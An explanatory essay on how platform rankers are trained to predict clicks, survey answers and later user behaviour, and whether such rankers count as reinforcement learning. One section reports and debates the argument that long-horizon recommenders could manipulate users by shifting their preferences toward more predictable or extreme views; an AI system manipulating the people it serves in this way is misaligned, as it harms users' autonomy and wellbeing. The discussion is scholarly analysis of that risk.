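# Rankers trained to predict long-term outcomes, and whether they count as reinforcement learning

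## How rankers are trained and what reinforcement learning requires

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large to look through, such as posts for a feed or videos for a home page. The ranker, a model that scores each candidate item for one user, sets the order. Engineers mostly train rankers by supervised learning, which means fitting a model to past examples with known outcomes. The outcome is usually an immediate reaction, such as a click, a like or the minutes watched. Some platforms also train rankers to predict later outcomes, such as how satisfied the user says they were or whether they come back next week.

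A supervised ranker trained to predict a long-term outcome looks ahead in some sense, but it doesn't model how its own choices change the user. Reinforcement learning, which is about choosing actions for their long-run results, deals with those changes. Whether such a ranker counts as reinforcement learning is partly a question of definition, but people also draw conclusions from the answer about how strongly the system will influence its users.

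### One request through a feed

Instagram's discovery page, Explore, has billions of items to choose from, according to Meta (2023), and must load at once, so a slower, more accurate model can't score them all. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) divides the work into sourcing (or retrieval), early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking. Sourcing gathers candidates. A light "two-tower" network then narrows them down by representing the user and each item as lists of numbers and measuring how similar the user's list is to each item's, which takes little computation. The 100 best items go on to the last stage, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*.

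There a heavier network predicts several reactions to each item at once, such as a like or a save. For the main feed, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists predictions of how likely the user is to swipe through a whole carousel of pictures, enjoy the post, and skip it.

Each item now has several probabilities attached, and the page needs a single order. The score formula supplies it. *Instagram Explore*, a set of engineering notes, reproduces the one Meta uses, which comes to this:

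score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of a click, p₂ that of a like and p₃ that of a request to see less such content, and each w is a weight that engineers set. Each further reaction adds a term. With invented weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 20 for a request to see less, an item with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.4% scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.07. A second item with probabilities of 6%, 2% and 0.1% scores 0.06 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.14 and ranks higher, although users are less likely to click it. If all the weights were 1, the first item would rank higher.

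X (formerly Twitter) builds its main feed the same way. Its published code draws candidates from accounts the user follows and from other accounts, uses a transformer model to predict the probabilities of various kinds of engagement, and combines those probabilities using weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that reactions signaling dislike carry negative weights, but the documentation leaves out the values. Twitter published its weights in 2023, but had to do so separately from the code because it changes them so often that it stores them elsewhere, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A good deal of what a feed optimizes therefore depends on a short list of weights that people adjust outside any trained model.

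### Learning from the log

The probabilities come from a log. Whenever the feed shows an item, the platform records what it knew about the user, which item it showed, and what the user did. The last of these is the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model f so as to make the average error over all rows as small as possible:

average over the log of L( y, f(s, a) )

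Here s stands for the user and the circumstances, a for the item, y for the label, and L for a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from what happened. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan reduces the result to the question of how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post. The answers are imprecise, and he estimates that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Individual behavior is hard to predict, and these models are more accurate in the aggregate.

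Training penalizes a ranker only for inaccurate click predictions and does not reward it when users click more. Clicks increase because, after training, the platform sorts items by these predictions. The training data come from the incumbent policy, the system that was choosing items when the platform recorded the data, so the model learns how people reacted to that system's choices.

Companies care about revenue and about people coming back, but according to Narayanan, these goals are of little use when deciding what to show one user, because there is no good way to measure how a single placement affects revenue or whether the user returns. Engagement, such as clicks, can be measured for every post, so rankers are trained to predict that instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, calls this kind of prediction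 "myopic" and describes it as the normal practice. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024), a paper from Spotify, found that companies still "almost invariably" train these systems on short-term metrics.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning

A contextual bandit goes one step beyond supervised ranking. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because the problem resembles that of a gambler who must learn which of several machines pays best while playing them. In recommendation, the machines are items and the context is the user. The system usually shows the item with the highest expected payout, or reward, but occasionally tries one with little data to learn how well it does. It is designed to maximize reward, whereas a supervised model is trained to predict accurately. However, the reward is still immediate, and each recommendation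 is treated as a separate decision.

Full reinforcement learning does not make that last assumption. Maystre and colleagues describe it as optimizing a whole sequence of interactions with one person, in which a recommendation made now can change how well later ones work.

| Method | What it optimizes | Does it try uncertain items? | What it counts beyond the immediate reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
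| Supervised ranking | Accuracy of the predicted label on logged rows; sorting by the prediction is a separate step | Not by itself | Only what the label happens to include |
| Contextual bandit | Expected immediate reward of the chosen item | Yes | Nothing |
| Full reinforcement learning | Expected reward over the whole sequence | Yes when it learns live, no when it learns from old logs | All later rewards, usually at a discount |

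The terms of reinforcement learning fit a recommender fairly well. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) defines the state as the current user together with their history on the service, the action as the item or items recommended, the reward as the user's feedback, and the transition as the effect of the recommendation on the state. Ie and colleagues describe the state in more detail. It includes fairly fixed facts such as declared interests, temporary ones such as the time of day, and summaries of what the system recommended before and how the user responded. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

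What the policy should maximize is the cumulative reward, the sum of the rewards from the present action onwards:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The reward r₁ follows the current recommendation, r₂ follows the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward matters when γ is 0. As γ approaches 1, the system gives later rewards more weight.

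How much weight a reinforcement learning system gives to long-term rewards depends on its discount factor, γ. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier systems, a news recommender with a γ of 0.4 and a product recommender with a γ of 0.9. At 0.9, a reward ten recommendations after the present one counts for about a third of its full value. At 0.4, it counts for about one ten-thousandth, so the news system is reinforcement learning in form but effectively optimizes for only the next two or three articles.

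The action value is the cumulative reward to expect from taking a particular action in a particular state and following a stated policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ G | state s, action a, then policy π ]

E is the expected value, an average over everything that might happen, and π is the policy. A system can use Q to account for long-term outcomes without planning. It picks the item with the highest Q, much as an ordinary ranker picks the item with the highest score. When Q gives the action values of the old policy, picking items this way is a policy improvement step, which under suitable conditions yields a policy at least as good as the old one.

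Estimating Q is the hard part. For a recommender, Q measures how a single departure from the current policy affects months of later use. Maystre and colleagues compare this to estimating how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Even large, lasting changes to recommendations often have effects that can't be distinguished from noise in user behaviour.

Long-term outcomes are noisy, and they also raise the problem of credit assignment, which means deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. Maystre and colleagues imagine a listener who finds a podcast through a search, sees it again in recommendations, and is still listening sixty days later. The credit might go to the recommendation that led to the discovery, to the later ones that brought the show back, or to a playlist that came before all of them. The credit each action deserves also depends on the others,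 since suggesting the show on the first day may be worth a lot only if the system will keep recommending it.

### The delayed-credit criterion

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to found the modern field, distinguish reinforcement learning from other kinds of learning by two features, trial-and-error search and delayed reward. The learner has to discover by trying which actions bring reward, and an action can affect the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. *Introduction* (1992), a short piece in the journal *Machine Learning*, names the same two features.

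Trial and error does very little to distinguish rankers that use reinforcement learning from those that don't. A platform that shows items, logs the reactions and retrains on the log is already doing a slow kind of trial and error, whatever method it uses to fit the model. And some reinforcement learning tries nothing new while it learns. The Spotify team, for example, works from historical data, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The distinction therefore has to rest on delayed reward. This gives the delayed-credit criterion, under which a system counts as reinforcement learning only if its actions get credit for consequences that arrive through later states.

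This is stricter than the text it comes from. The 1992 piece mentions delayed effects in "the most interesting and challenging cases", which allows for easier cases without them, and many researchers classify bandits as the easy case of reinforcement learning. That usage is fine, but it means the term doesn't show whether a system takes later consequences into account, which is what people worried about the effects on users want to know.

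The criterion still admits two readings, because "reinforcement learning" is the name of a problem and also of the methods for solving it.

If reinforcement learning is defined as a type of problem, a task qualifies when the aim is reward over time and actions change the states in which later rewards arise. Any method that does such a task reasonably well then counts as reinforcement learning, which could include a supervised model trained on the right label. Some writers apply the term to recommendation in general. Towards Data Science's *Recommender systems*, for example, treats it as a reinforcement learning problem with slow updates in batches. Used that loosely, the term covers nearly every app that people return to, including apps whose rankers only predict clicks.

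The algorithm reading requires the training procedure itself to pass credit from one step to another. SARSA, which Ie and colleagues used in a live test on the YouTube home page, does this by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate of the action value at the next step, then moving the earlier estimate towards that sum. Repeated updates pass credit for a late reward back to the actions that led up to it. An ordinary supervised ranker doesn't pass credit between steps, because its training treats each labelled row as unconnected to the others.

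A ranker trained to predict, say, a user's total listening over the next two months can therefore count as reinforcement learning if the term means a type of problem, but not if it means a type of algorithm. The boundary of the algorithm definition is also unclear. Monte Carlo methods, among the oldest in reinforcement learning, wait until a sequence ends, add up the rewards and fit a model to the total, which is hard to distinguish from supervised learning with an unusual label.

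### Labels that arrive late

A delayed label does not determine whether a ranker meets the criterion. Suppose someone clicks on a recommended coat, and the shop confirms the sale three days later. This is delayed feedback, but the result does not depend on what the system recommended in between. The engineers only need to wait a few days before training on that example. A bandit could use the same label, since the reward is attributed entirely to one recommendation.

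The podcast habit is a delayed consequence. The user listened for sixty days because the first recommendation changed what they knew and liked, and later recommendations built on that change. If the system had stopped showing the podcast after the first week, the first recommendation might have led to a much lower total.

A useful test is whether the label would have been different if the system had made other recommendations in the meantime. Real cases can fall in between. If the shop's site keeps showing the coat during those three days, the sale is partly a result of those reminders, so the label reflects some delayed consequence as well as delayed feedback.

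### Why the classification matters

A system that gets credit for later consequences can, at least in principle, gain from changing the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-horizon optimization gives a recommender a direct incentive to manipulate people, in particular by shifting their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If they are right, it is important to know which deployed systems optimize in this way. The answer also affects what the record of social media can teach us about reinforcement learning, since people often cite harms done by feeds as evidence of its effects on the public.

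The best-known account of this kind is in *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of Carroll's co-authors. Russell describes content-selection algorithms typically designed to maximize click-through. He argues that they do this by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, "in order to maximize its own reward". He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Russell applies the vocabulary of reinforcement learning (state, environment and reward) to systems he describes as maximizing clicks, although the passage, at least as critics quote it, never uses the words "reinforcement learning".

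zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave in this way and doubted that current ones do. Making people more predictable is hard, the post argues, so noise would swamp any gain from it, and so would the much simpler gain from showing people what they already want to click. A commenter, reallyeli, put the rival explanation more bluntly: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks feeds it to them. They may well become more extreme as a result, but the selection does not depend on that. reallyeli also proposed a way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose extreme content did not make people more predictable. Would training still favour a model that shows it? reallyeli guessed yes, because the content gets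 clicks in the short term anyway.

Some people also infer harm from the use of reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Flodorner, pointed out that Facebook had tested deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. Flodorner became noticeably more worried on learning that Facebook had used it instead of a bandit, but conceded that a bandit might have worked as well. A commenter on the Alignment Forum went further, writing that companies were spending billions on "competitive RL agents" that plausibly already select much of what people see. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this armchair reasoning was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to make it likely, and that the data he had seen did not favour it.

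Nobody in these exchanges had data from inside a platform, and Shah said that better evidence might exist, but part of the dispute doesn't depend on data. SamClarke, another participant in the forum thread, defended Russell by saying that changing users' preferences is a good strategy for minimizing the loss in training, whatever one thinks about intentions. That strategy can't work for a click-trained ranker fitted once to a fixed log, because the model's predictions can't change what the people in the log already did. Influence on users can affect the result only if the label extends far enough into the future to include it, or if something outside the single training run selects for it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) raises the second possibility, suggesting that repeated retraining and tuning of supervised systems might push them towards long-term manipulative strategies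 even without reinforcement learning.

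## Rankers that predict survey answers

A click shows that somebody opened a video, but not whether it was worth opening. To find out, several large video services now put short questions in the feed and train models to predict the answers. This is still ordinary supervised learning, with survey answers instead of clicks as the labels.

YouTube turned to surveys after trying clicks and watch time. According to YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, the company learned in 2011 that people often click on videos without really watching them, so it began counting watch time in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. But people also stay up late watching things they later regret, so YouTube started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Not everyone fills in the survey, so YouTube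 trains a model to predict the missing answers and checks it against real answers kept out of the training. YouTube doesn't always follow the ratings. For example, it demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though a viewer may be very satisfied with them.

Fortune (2019) reported a spokeswoman's statement that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", with viewer surveys as one of the measures. YouTube still uses the surveys; Search Engine Journal quotes YouTube's Beaupré naming them alongside likes and dislikes. YouTube's current help page lists "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. However, a star rating measures satisfaction with a single video, and it's unclear whether that has much to do with long-term satisfaction.

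### From a question to a score

Asking about every video would annoy people, so the platform asks about a small random sample of views. Most users ignore the question, and those who answer aren't typical, so the platform gives some answers more weight than others. It then trains a model to predict the answer from data about the user and the video. The model can predict an answer for every candidate video, including the vast majority that nobody has rated, and the platform includes that prediction in its score formula.

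Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this. TikTok asks some users whether they liked a video they recently watched, and others whether a video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. To deal with nonresponse, the team trained a second model to predict whether a given user will answer at all. Each answer then counts in inverse proportion to that probability:

weight = 1 / P( user answers | survey shown )

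Suppose TikTok shows the survey 1,000 times to keen users, who answer 40 times and dislike 10 of the videos. It also shows it 1,000 times to reluctant users, who answer 10 times and dislike 5. The raw share of dislikes is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Keen users answer 4% of the time, so each of their answers gets a weight of 25, while reluctant users answer 1% of the time, so each of theirs gets a weight of 100. The weighted share is 750 out of 2,000, or 37.5%. TikTok would have found the same share if everybody had answered, provided that the users in each group who didn't answer had the same opinions as those who did.

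The method depends on that condition. If two users have the same features in the model but only the one who enjoyed the video answers, weighting can't recover the other's opinion. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

The survey model has a separate output for each answer option, and each output adds a weighted term to the score formula. TikTok trains these outputs to detect complaints, such as "I don't like it" or a report that the video is sexually suggestive, so the weights are presumably negative. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The only retention figure is a 0.01% long-term increase from an earlier change to the model's architecture.

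### Meta's question about interests

In January 2026 Meta described a similar model for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collects thousands of answers a day on a scale from 1 to 5, corrects them for sampling and nonresponse, and converts each one to a yes or a no.

A few thousand survey answers a day is not much data for training a large ranker, so Meta keeps its main ranking model and trains a small layer on top of it. The layer takes in the main model's predictions of how the user will react, plus some added features describing the user and the video. It outputs the probability that the user would say the video matches their interests. The main model has already learned from an enormous log, so the layer only has to learn how predicted reactions relate to survey answers.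 However, apart from the added features, the layer can't use anything about a person that the main model has missed.

Meta compared the model with its previous rule for guessing people's interests. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches the old rule identified and 63.2% of those the new model identified (the precision), so they still disagreed with more than a third of the new model's matches. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that users said matched their interests, up from 45.4% with the old rule.

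Meta includes the prediction in the score formula for late-stage ranking, where a high value modestly boosts the video and a low one demotes it. It also uses the prediction in retrieval, to update its profile of each user's interests and to train some of the models that gather candidates. The survey therefore also affects which videos reach the ranker.

In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. This is unsurprising, since Meta had trained the model on that survey question. The 5.2% rise in total engagement is more informative, because engagement can be measured without the survey. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure in its announcement.

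### Asking people whether they will come back

The Reels question is about the video the user has just seen. Another team at Meta instead asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this" (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media). The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The question could appear after any video in the feed, including one the user had skipped. Other users got either the Reels question about interests or a question about whether the video had been worth their time.

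The team then checked whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. They started with a model that used each user's past 28 days of activity, their actions that day, and their reaction to the video. It was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. Among users with little history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. For them, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of a revisit by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did.

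To use this in a feed, Bakhshi and colleagues needed a prediction for videos without answers. They trained a simple model, a logistic regression, to tell positive answers ("likely" or "very likely") from negative ones, leaving out the neutral answers. Its output p, the predicted probability of a positive answer, changes the ranking score as follows:

- p above 0.76: add α
- p from 0.38 to 0.76: no change
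- p below 0.38: subtract β × (0.38 − p)

Engineers set the constants α and β. A video with a p of 0.90 gets the same boost as one with a p of 0.77, but a video with a p of 0.18 loses twenty times as much as one with a p of 0.37. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted predictions would be right. They chose the lower one so that 60% of the demotions would be right, which means roughly two in five demotions would apply to videos that the user would have rated positively.

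In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 ± 0.026. Bakhshi and colleagues call this a change in percentage points, but sessions are a count, so they probably mean percent. That would be about three extra sessions per 10,000, and the lower end of the interval is barely above zero. Reported content fell by 1.36 and "not interested" feedback by 2.6 on the same scale. As at TikTok, the model reduced complaints much more than it increased sessions.

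The team's evidence covers next-day return and a two-week experiment, and they write that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". The survey also asks about one recommendation at a time, so it doesn't capture the rest of the session or the order in which videos appear. In the 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues had introduced the measure because, they said, clicks and likes failed to capture long-term satisfaction and retention. The published abstract refers to next-day retention instead, although the title still includes "Long-Term User Value".

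### Training the main ranker on the answers

TikTok and Meta add a survey prediction to the score. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses the answers to change the main ranker. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with "uncertain" as a third option. The question appears on about 0.5% of views and under 2% of users tap it, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. It appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half the video, so unlike Meta's return survey, it doesn't cover videos that people swipe away at once.

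In ordinary training, the few survey answers would have almost no effect because clicks and watch times far outnumber them. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate pathway on the answers, made of a small set of extra parameters (a technique called LoRA) and some layers of its own. The pathway learns to predict the answers without directly changing the main network. A further loss transfers what it learns to the main ranker. Given one video rated "satisfied" and one rated "dissatisfied", this loss trains the ranker to separate them by a wider margin than the pathway does. Once deployed, the system orders videos by the main ranker's score alone.

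That loss adapts direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on human preferences that grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kuaishou's ranker still doesn't count as reinforcement learning under the delayed-credit criterion, because each comparison uses only two answers about two videos and doesn't take into account anything that happens afterwards.

Kuaishou tested the system for seven days in two parts of its service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.929% in one and 0.531% in the other, watch time rose by about half a percent in both, and seven-day retention rose by 0.042% and 0.043%. A week is too short to show whether the extra time in the app is a sign of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization", as Li and colleagues take it to be.

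The same questionnaire can also provide a check on a ranker that learns from behaviour. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) compares the order based on predicted behaviours with the order implied by the answers, and treats the difference as a measure of how poorly behaviour reflects satisfaction. This assumes that the answers are roughly accurate, which depends on how serious the sampling and nonresponse problems above are.

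### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

All the rankers so far are supervised, but a survey model can also be part of a reinforcement learning system. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a system at Google, described in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. In more than two million survey answers, they found that people who had watched the same fraction of an item often rated it very differently, so time spent was a poor measure of satisfaction by itself. Only about 2% of users answered the survey, and most of the ratings were high, possibly because people tend to answer about things they liked. The team trained a model to predict whether a user would give an item four or five stars, and weighted low ratings more heavily so that it wouldn't predict high ratings for everything.

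So far this is much the same kind of model as TikTok's or Meta's. The Google team, however, used its prediction to define a reward. In the version that worked best, the reward for a recommendation is the engagement it received multiplied by the predicted probability of satisfaction, or zero if that probability falls below 0.75. They then trained a policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. For each logged recommendation, the algorithm adjusts the policy by

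G × ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the cumulative reward from that recommendation onwards, and the second factor is the change to the policy's parameters that makes the recommendation more likely. A further factor corrects for the fact that older policies chose the items in the log.

A feed might show someone a beginner's chess video that they find dull. It still gets them interested, and over the next few days they watch a dozen better chess videos. A ranker that predicts survey answers would learn to score the beginner's video low for similar people. REINFORCE would credit the beginner's video with part of the discounted reward from the later ones. The Google system therefore meets the delayed-credit criterion and the supervised rankers don't, even though both could use the same satisfaction predictor. So a platform that predicts survey answers may or may not use reinforcement learning.

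The live test ran for over a month. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. The control group's system also used REINFORCE, but with a reward based only on engagement, so the gain comes from adding satisfaction to the reward. The result is not evidence that reinforcement learning works better than supervised ranking. The policy only proposed candidates, and a separate ranker decided the final order.

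### Sparse answers and delayed consequences

Engineers who work with surveys complain that answers are sparse, while reinforcement learning researchers worry about delayed rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones. With delayed rewards, an action may have effects all the time that only show up later, whereas with sparse rewards, most actions don't affect the outcome at all. Survey answers are sparse in a slightly different sense, because users presumably have some opinion of most videos they watch but the platform rarely hears it. Engineers weight the answers they have and predict the missing ones, and neither step involves working out which earlier recommendation deserves the credit.

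A survey answer given seconds after a video is an immediate outcome, because the system recommends nothing in between that could change it. Earlier recommendations can still affect the answer. For example, someone may enjoy a chess video because the system has recommended chess videos to them for months. But supervised training attributes the answer only to the video they just watched.

The question about returning is a harder case because it is explicitly about later behaviour, but Meta records only a forecast that the user makes on the spot. Like an action value, this forecast estimates the future from the present. However, an algorithm such as SARSA corrects its estimate using what happened next, whereas the model that predicts the answers is trained to match the user's forecast, whether or not it is accurate. If people overestimate how often they will come back for woodworking videos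 and underestimate how often they will come back for celebrity gossip, the ranker will learn both mistakes, so later states get credit only to the extent that users can judge their own future behaviour.

The question is also about what people expect to do, which may not be what they want to do. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that users may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Someone who wishes they could stay off the app could therefore truthfully answer "very likely".

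Observed revisits did influence the system, through the researchers' choice of question. Bakhshi and colleagues singled out this question because its answers predict revisits. If the question about time well spent had predicted revisits better, they might have built the ranker on that instead, and the feed would have been different.

The influence is very small, though, because picking one question out of three determines which opinion the ranker predicts but carries almost no information about which videos bring people back. The team trained the model on the answers alone and set its thresholds by how well it predicted them. The jump from 78% to 83% may also reflect differences between users as much as differences between videos. People who like an app will tend to answer "very likely" and to come back whatever they have just watched. The baseline's data on past activity should account for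 some of that, but probably not all. Only the live test measures what happens when the feed ranks by these forecasts, and in that test the effect on return was tiny.

The objection doesn't apply to the Reels model. Its survey question about interests did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta deployed the model and says that retention improved. A question can apparently be useful for ranking even if it does little to predict revisits.

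If a platform tried hundreds of survey wordings in live tests and kept whichever one raised retention most, it would be choosing the label based on users' later behaviour, much as it can choose the weights in a score formula. But the tests would only measure each wording's overall effect, without showing which recommendations had brought people back. A supervised ranker can learn that only if the label records what each user did afterwards.

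## Rankers that predict what the user does later

A platform logs almost everything people do in its app after a recommendation, but turning that log into a training target is hard. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* that supervised learning usually lacks a target for long-term engagement, and they instead designed a reinforcement learning system at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Engineers at Pinterest have since built several such targets from ordinary logs.

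### From a log to a label

To add a later outcome to a row of training data, engineers use the log to find what the same user did after the recommendation, up to a cutoff, called the label's horizon, such as the end of the session or week. They choose which of those events count, give each a value, usually discount the more distant ones, and add up the values.

Each row now has one more number. The ranker gets another output, called a prediction head, which learns to predict that number from what the platform knew when it made the recommendation. The score formula then includes this prediction with its own weight.

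A long window captures more of what the platform cares about, but also more that is unrelated to the recommendation, such as the effect of a rainy Sunday. Zou and colleagues raise this problem for Monte Carlo methods, which also add up everything that follows an action. Because the totals vary a lot and there are billions of items to choose from, it's hard to tell which items made a difference.

A long window also leaves the newest rows unfinished. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Pinterest, a service for finding and collecting pictures, clicks on saved pictures within a week amount to about 9% of saves, and same-day clicks to 4.7%. Engineers who started training at the end of the first day and counted "not yet" as "no" would miss nearly half of the clicks that come within a week. They could leave out every row less than a week old, but then the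 ranker would learn nothing from the past week. They could also pick a label that arrives sooner, or use a statistical method that can learn from unfinished rows. Pinterest has mostly picked labels that arrive soon, while LinkedIn used a statistical method of this kind for its notifications.

### How Pinterest chose its labels

Pinterest calls its pictures pins. Tapping one opens a larger view with a feed of similar pins underneath, and tapping one of those opens another such page. Pinterest's engineers call the resulting chain a rabbit hole.

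In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) wanted Pinterest's rankers to bring people back more often. Revisits are hard to train on directly because they are sparse, come late, and are only slightly explained by any one recommendation. The team therefore built labels from things people do during a session that predict whether they will keep coming back.

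The researchers took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and recorded what each one did on a given day. About 4% of these users went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to identify that 4% from the one day's behavior. They started with 174 measures, such as saves and searches, and combined them into about a thousand candidate predictors.

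On data it hadn't seen, the model had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random user who became active higher than a random user who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model would forecast poorly for any individual user, but Wang and colleagues only needed it to narrow down the candidates before live tests, and they consider the signal good enough for that.

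The screening also found a complication for rankers trained on clicks, because whether clicks predicted more or less lasting activity depended on how they were measured. Clicking more pins in a day than the user had in the past predicted more, but people who see more pins also click more of them. When the team divided each count by the number of pins shown and subtracted the user's usual rate, unusually frequent clicking predicted *less* lasting activity. Light contact with many different topics also changed from a positive to a negative predictor. Saves, long chains of similar pins, and deep engagement with varied topics were positive predictors under both measures.

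The screening compares users' days, but the labels describe single recommendations. The screening shows that people who save unusually often on a given day tend to be active over the next two weeks, not that a pin which leads to a save makes anyone more active.

### Adding up the rest of the session

The main label adds up what the user does after the recommendation, until the session ends:

R = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ

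Here r₁ is the value of the user's first action after the recommendation, r₂ is the value of the second, n is the number of actions left in the session, and γ is again the discount factor. Engineers set the values of saves, downloads and screenshots. Opening another pin has a value of zero.

Suppose someone opens a bookcase shown in the home feed, then opens a second, saves a third, opens a fourth and downloads a fifth. With an invented γ of 0.8, a value of 1 for a save and 2 for a download, the first bookcase gets 0.8 × 1 for the save plus 0.8³ × 2 for the download, or about 1.82. With a γ of 0.5, it would get 0.75. A ranker trained on clicks would use only the fact that the user opened the first bookcase.

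The sum has the same form as the cumulative reward in reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether the prediction is an action value. Wang and colleagues make the more modest claim that supervised signals from observed trajectories serve as "a practical surrogate for the long-horizon rewards". Using these signals also lets them avoid REINFORCE-style policy-gradient training, which Google used in its satisfaction system. They consider such training hard to carry out and to deploy across the different parts of an app.

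The label stops at the end of the session, so it doesn't count a visit next week. That is a short horizon for a method meant to improve long-term engagement. The label's connection to retention depends on the screening and the live tests.

Pinterest first computed these sums in advance and stored them in a table. To change the discount or the list of actions, engineers had to rebuild the table and every training set that relied on it, which took about three weeks. Now the system attaches the user's actions for the rest of the day to each row and computes the label while the training data load. Engineers can take a new label from idea to experiment in about two days.

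Wang and colleagues built two other kinds of label. One is a negative label for cases where the user opens a pin, leaves it within about a second and does nothing of value afterwards. These cases happen about as often as saves, so there is plenty of data. The prediction has a negative weight in the score formula.

The other label rewards new interests, which Pinterest calls "use cases". The system compares each pin with the clusters of pins the user already likes, and counts it as new if it resembles none of them. If the user engages with a new pin, that example counts double in training. The platform can assign this label as soon as the user reacts, without waiting for later behavior. It counts as long-term only because the engineers think people who find more uses for Pinterest will stay longer.

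### The live tests, and a launch that went wrong

Pinterest tried all three on the home feed, each on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The results differed between core and non-core users, two groups defined by how people use the app, including how often.

| Label | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, non-core users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, non-core users |
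|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Pins abandoned at once | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

A session is "successful" if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes saving, searching and opening a pin. That standard is easy to meet, and the list overlaps with the actions the deeper-session label rewards. The number of weekly active users is better evidence of retention, and it rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session label. Pinterest then added this label to its notification ranker, and weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. In search, the share of searches that led to a click, a save or something similar rose by 0.25%.

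The figures for abandoned pins come from a second attempt. At first the team used the same threshold for all users and counted a pin as abandoned if the user left it within a second and did nothing useful later. Overall results for the home feed improved, but when the team measured for longer, engagement and retention among non-core users were falling. The change also sent more people from the home feed into chains of similar pins while reducing engagement that started elsewhere in the app.

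The team went back to the data and found that the chance of a later save or click climbs steeply after core users have looked at a pin for about a second, but after only about half a second for non-core users. The label had therefore been treating many ordinary glances by non-core users as signs of dislike. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for non-core users, kept it at one second for core users, and adjusted the weights in the score formula again. In a month-long test of this version, successful sessions rose, people hid and reported fewer pins, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups.

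A ranker that predicted the first version of the label perfectly could still have driven occasional users away, and the early results from the home feed showed no sign of this problem.

### Saved pins that people go back to

Pinterest's other long-term label does include actions after the end of the day. Jiang and colleagues built it for the feed of similar pins shown under an opened pin. The label is positive if the user saves a recommended pin and later goes back to it in their own collection. Only the saved pin gets credit for the return, not anything else the user saw in between.

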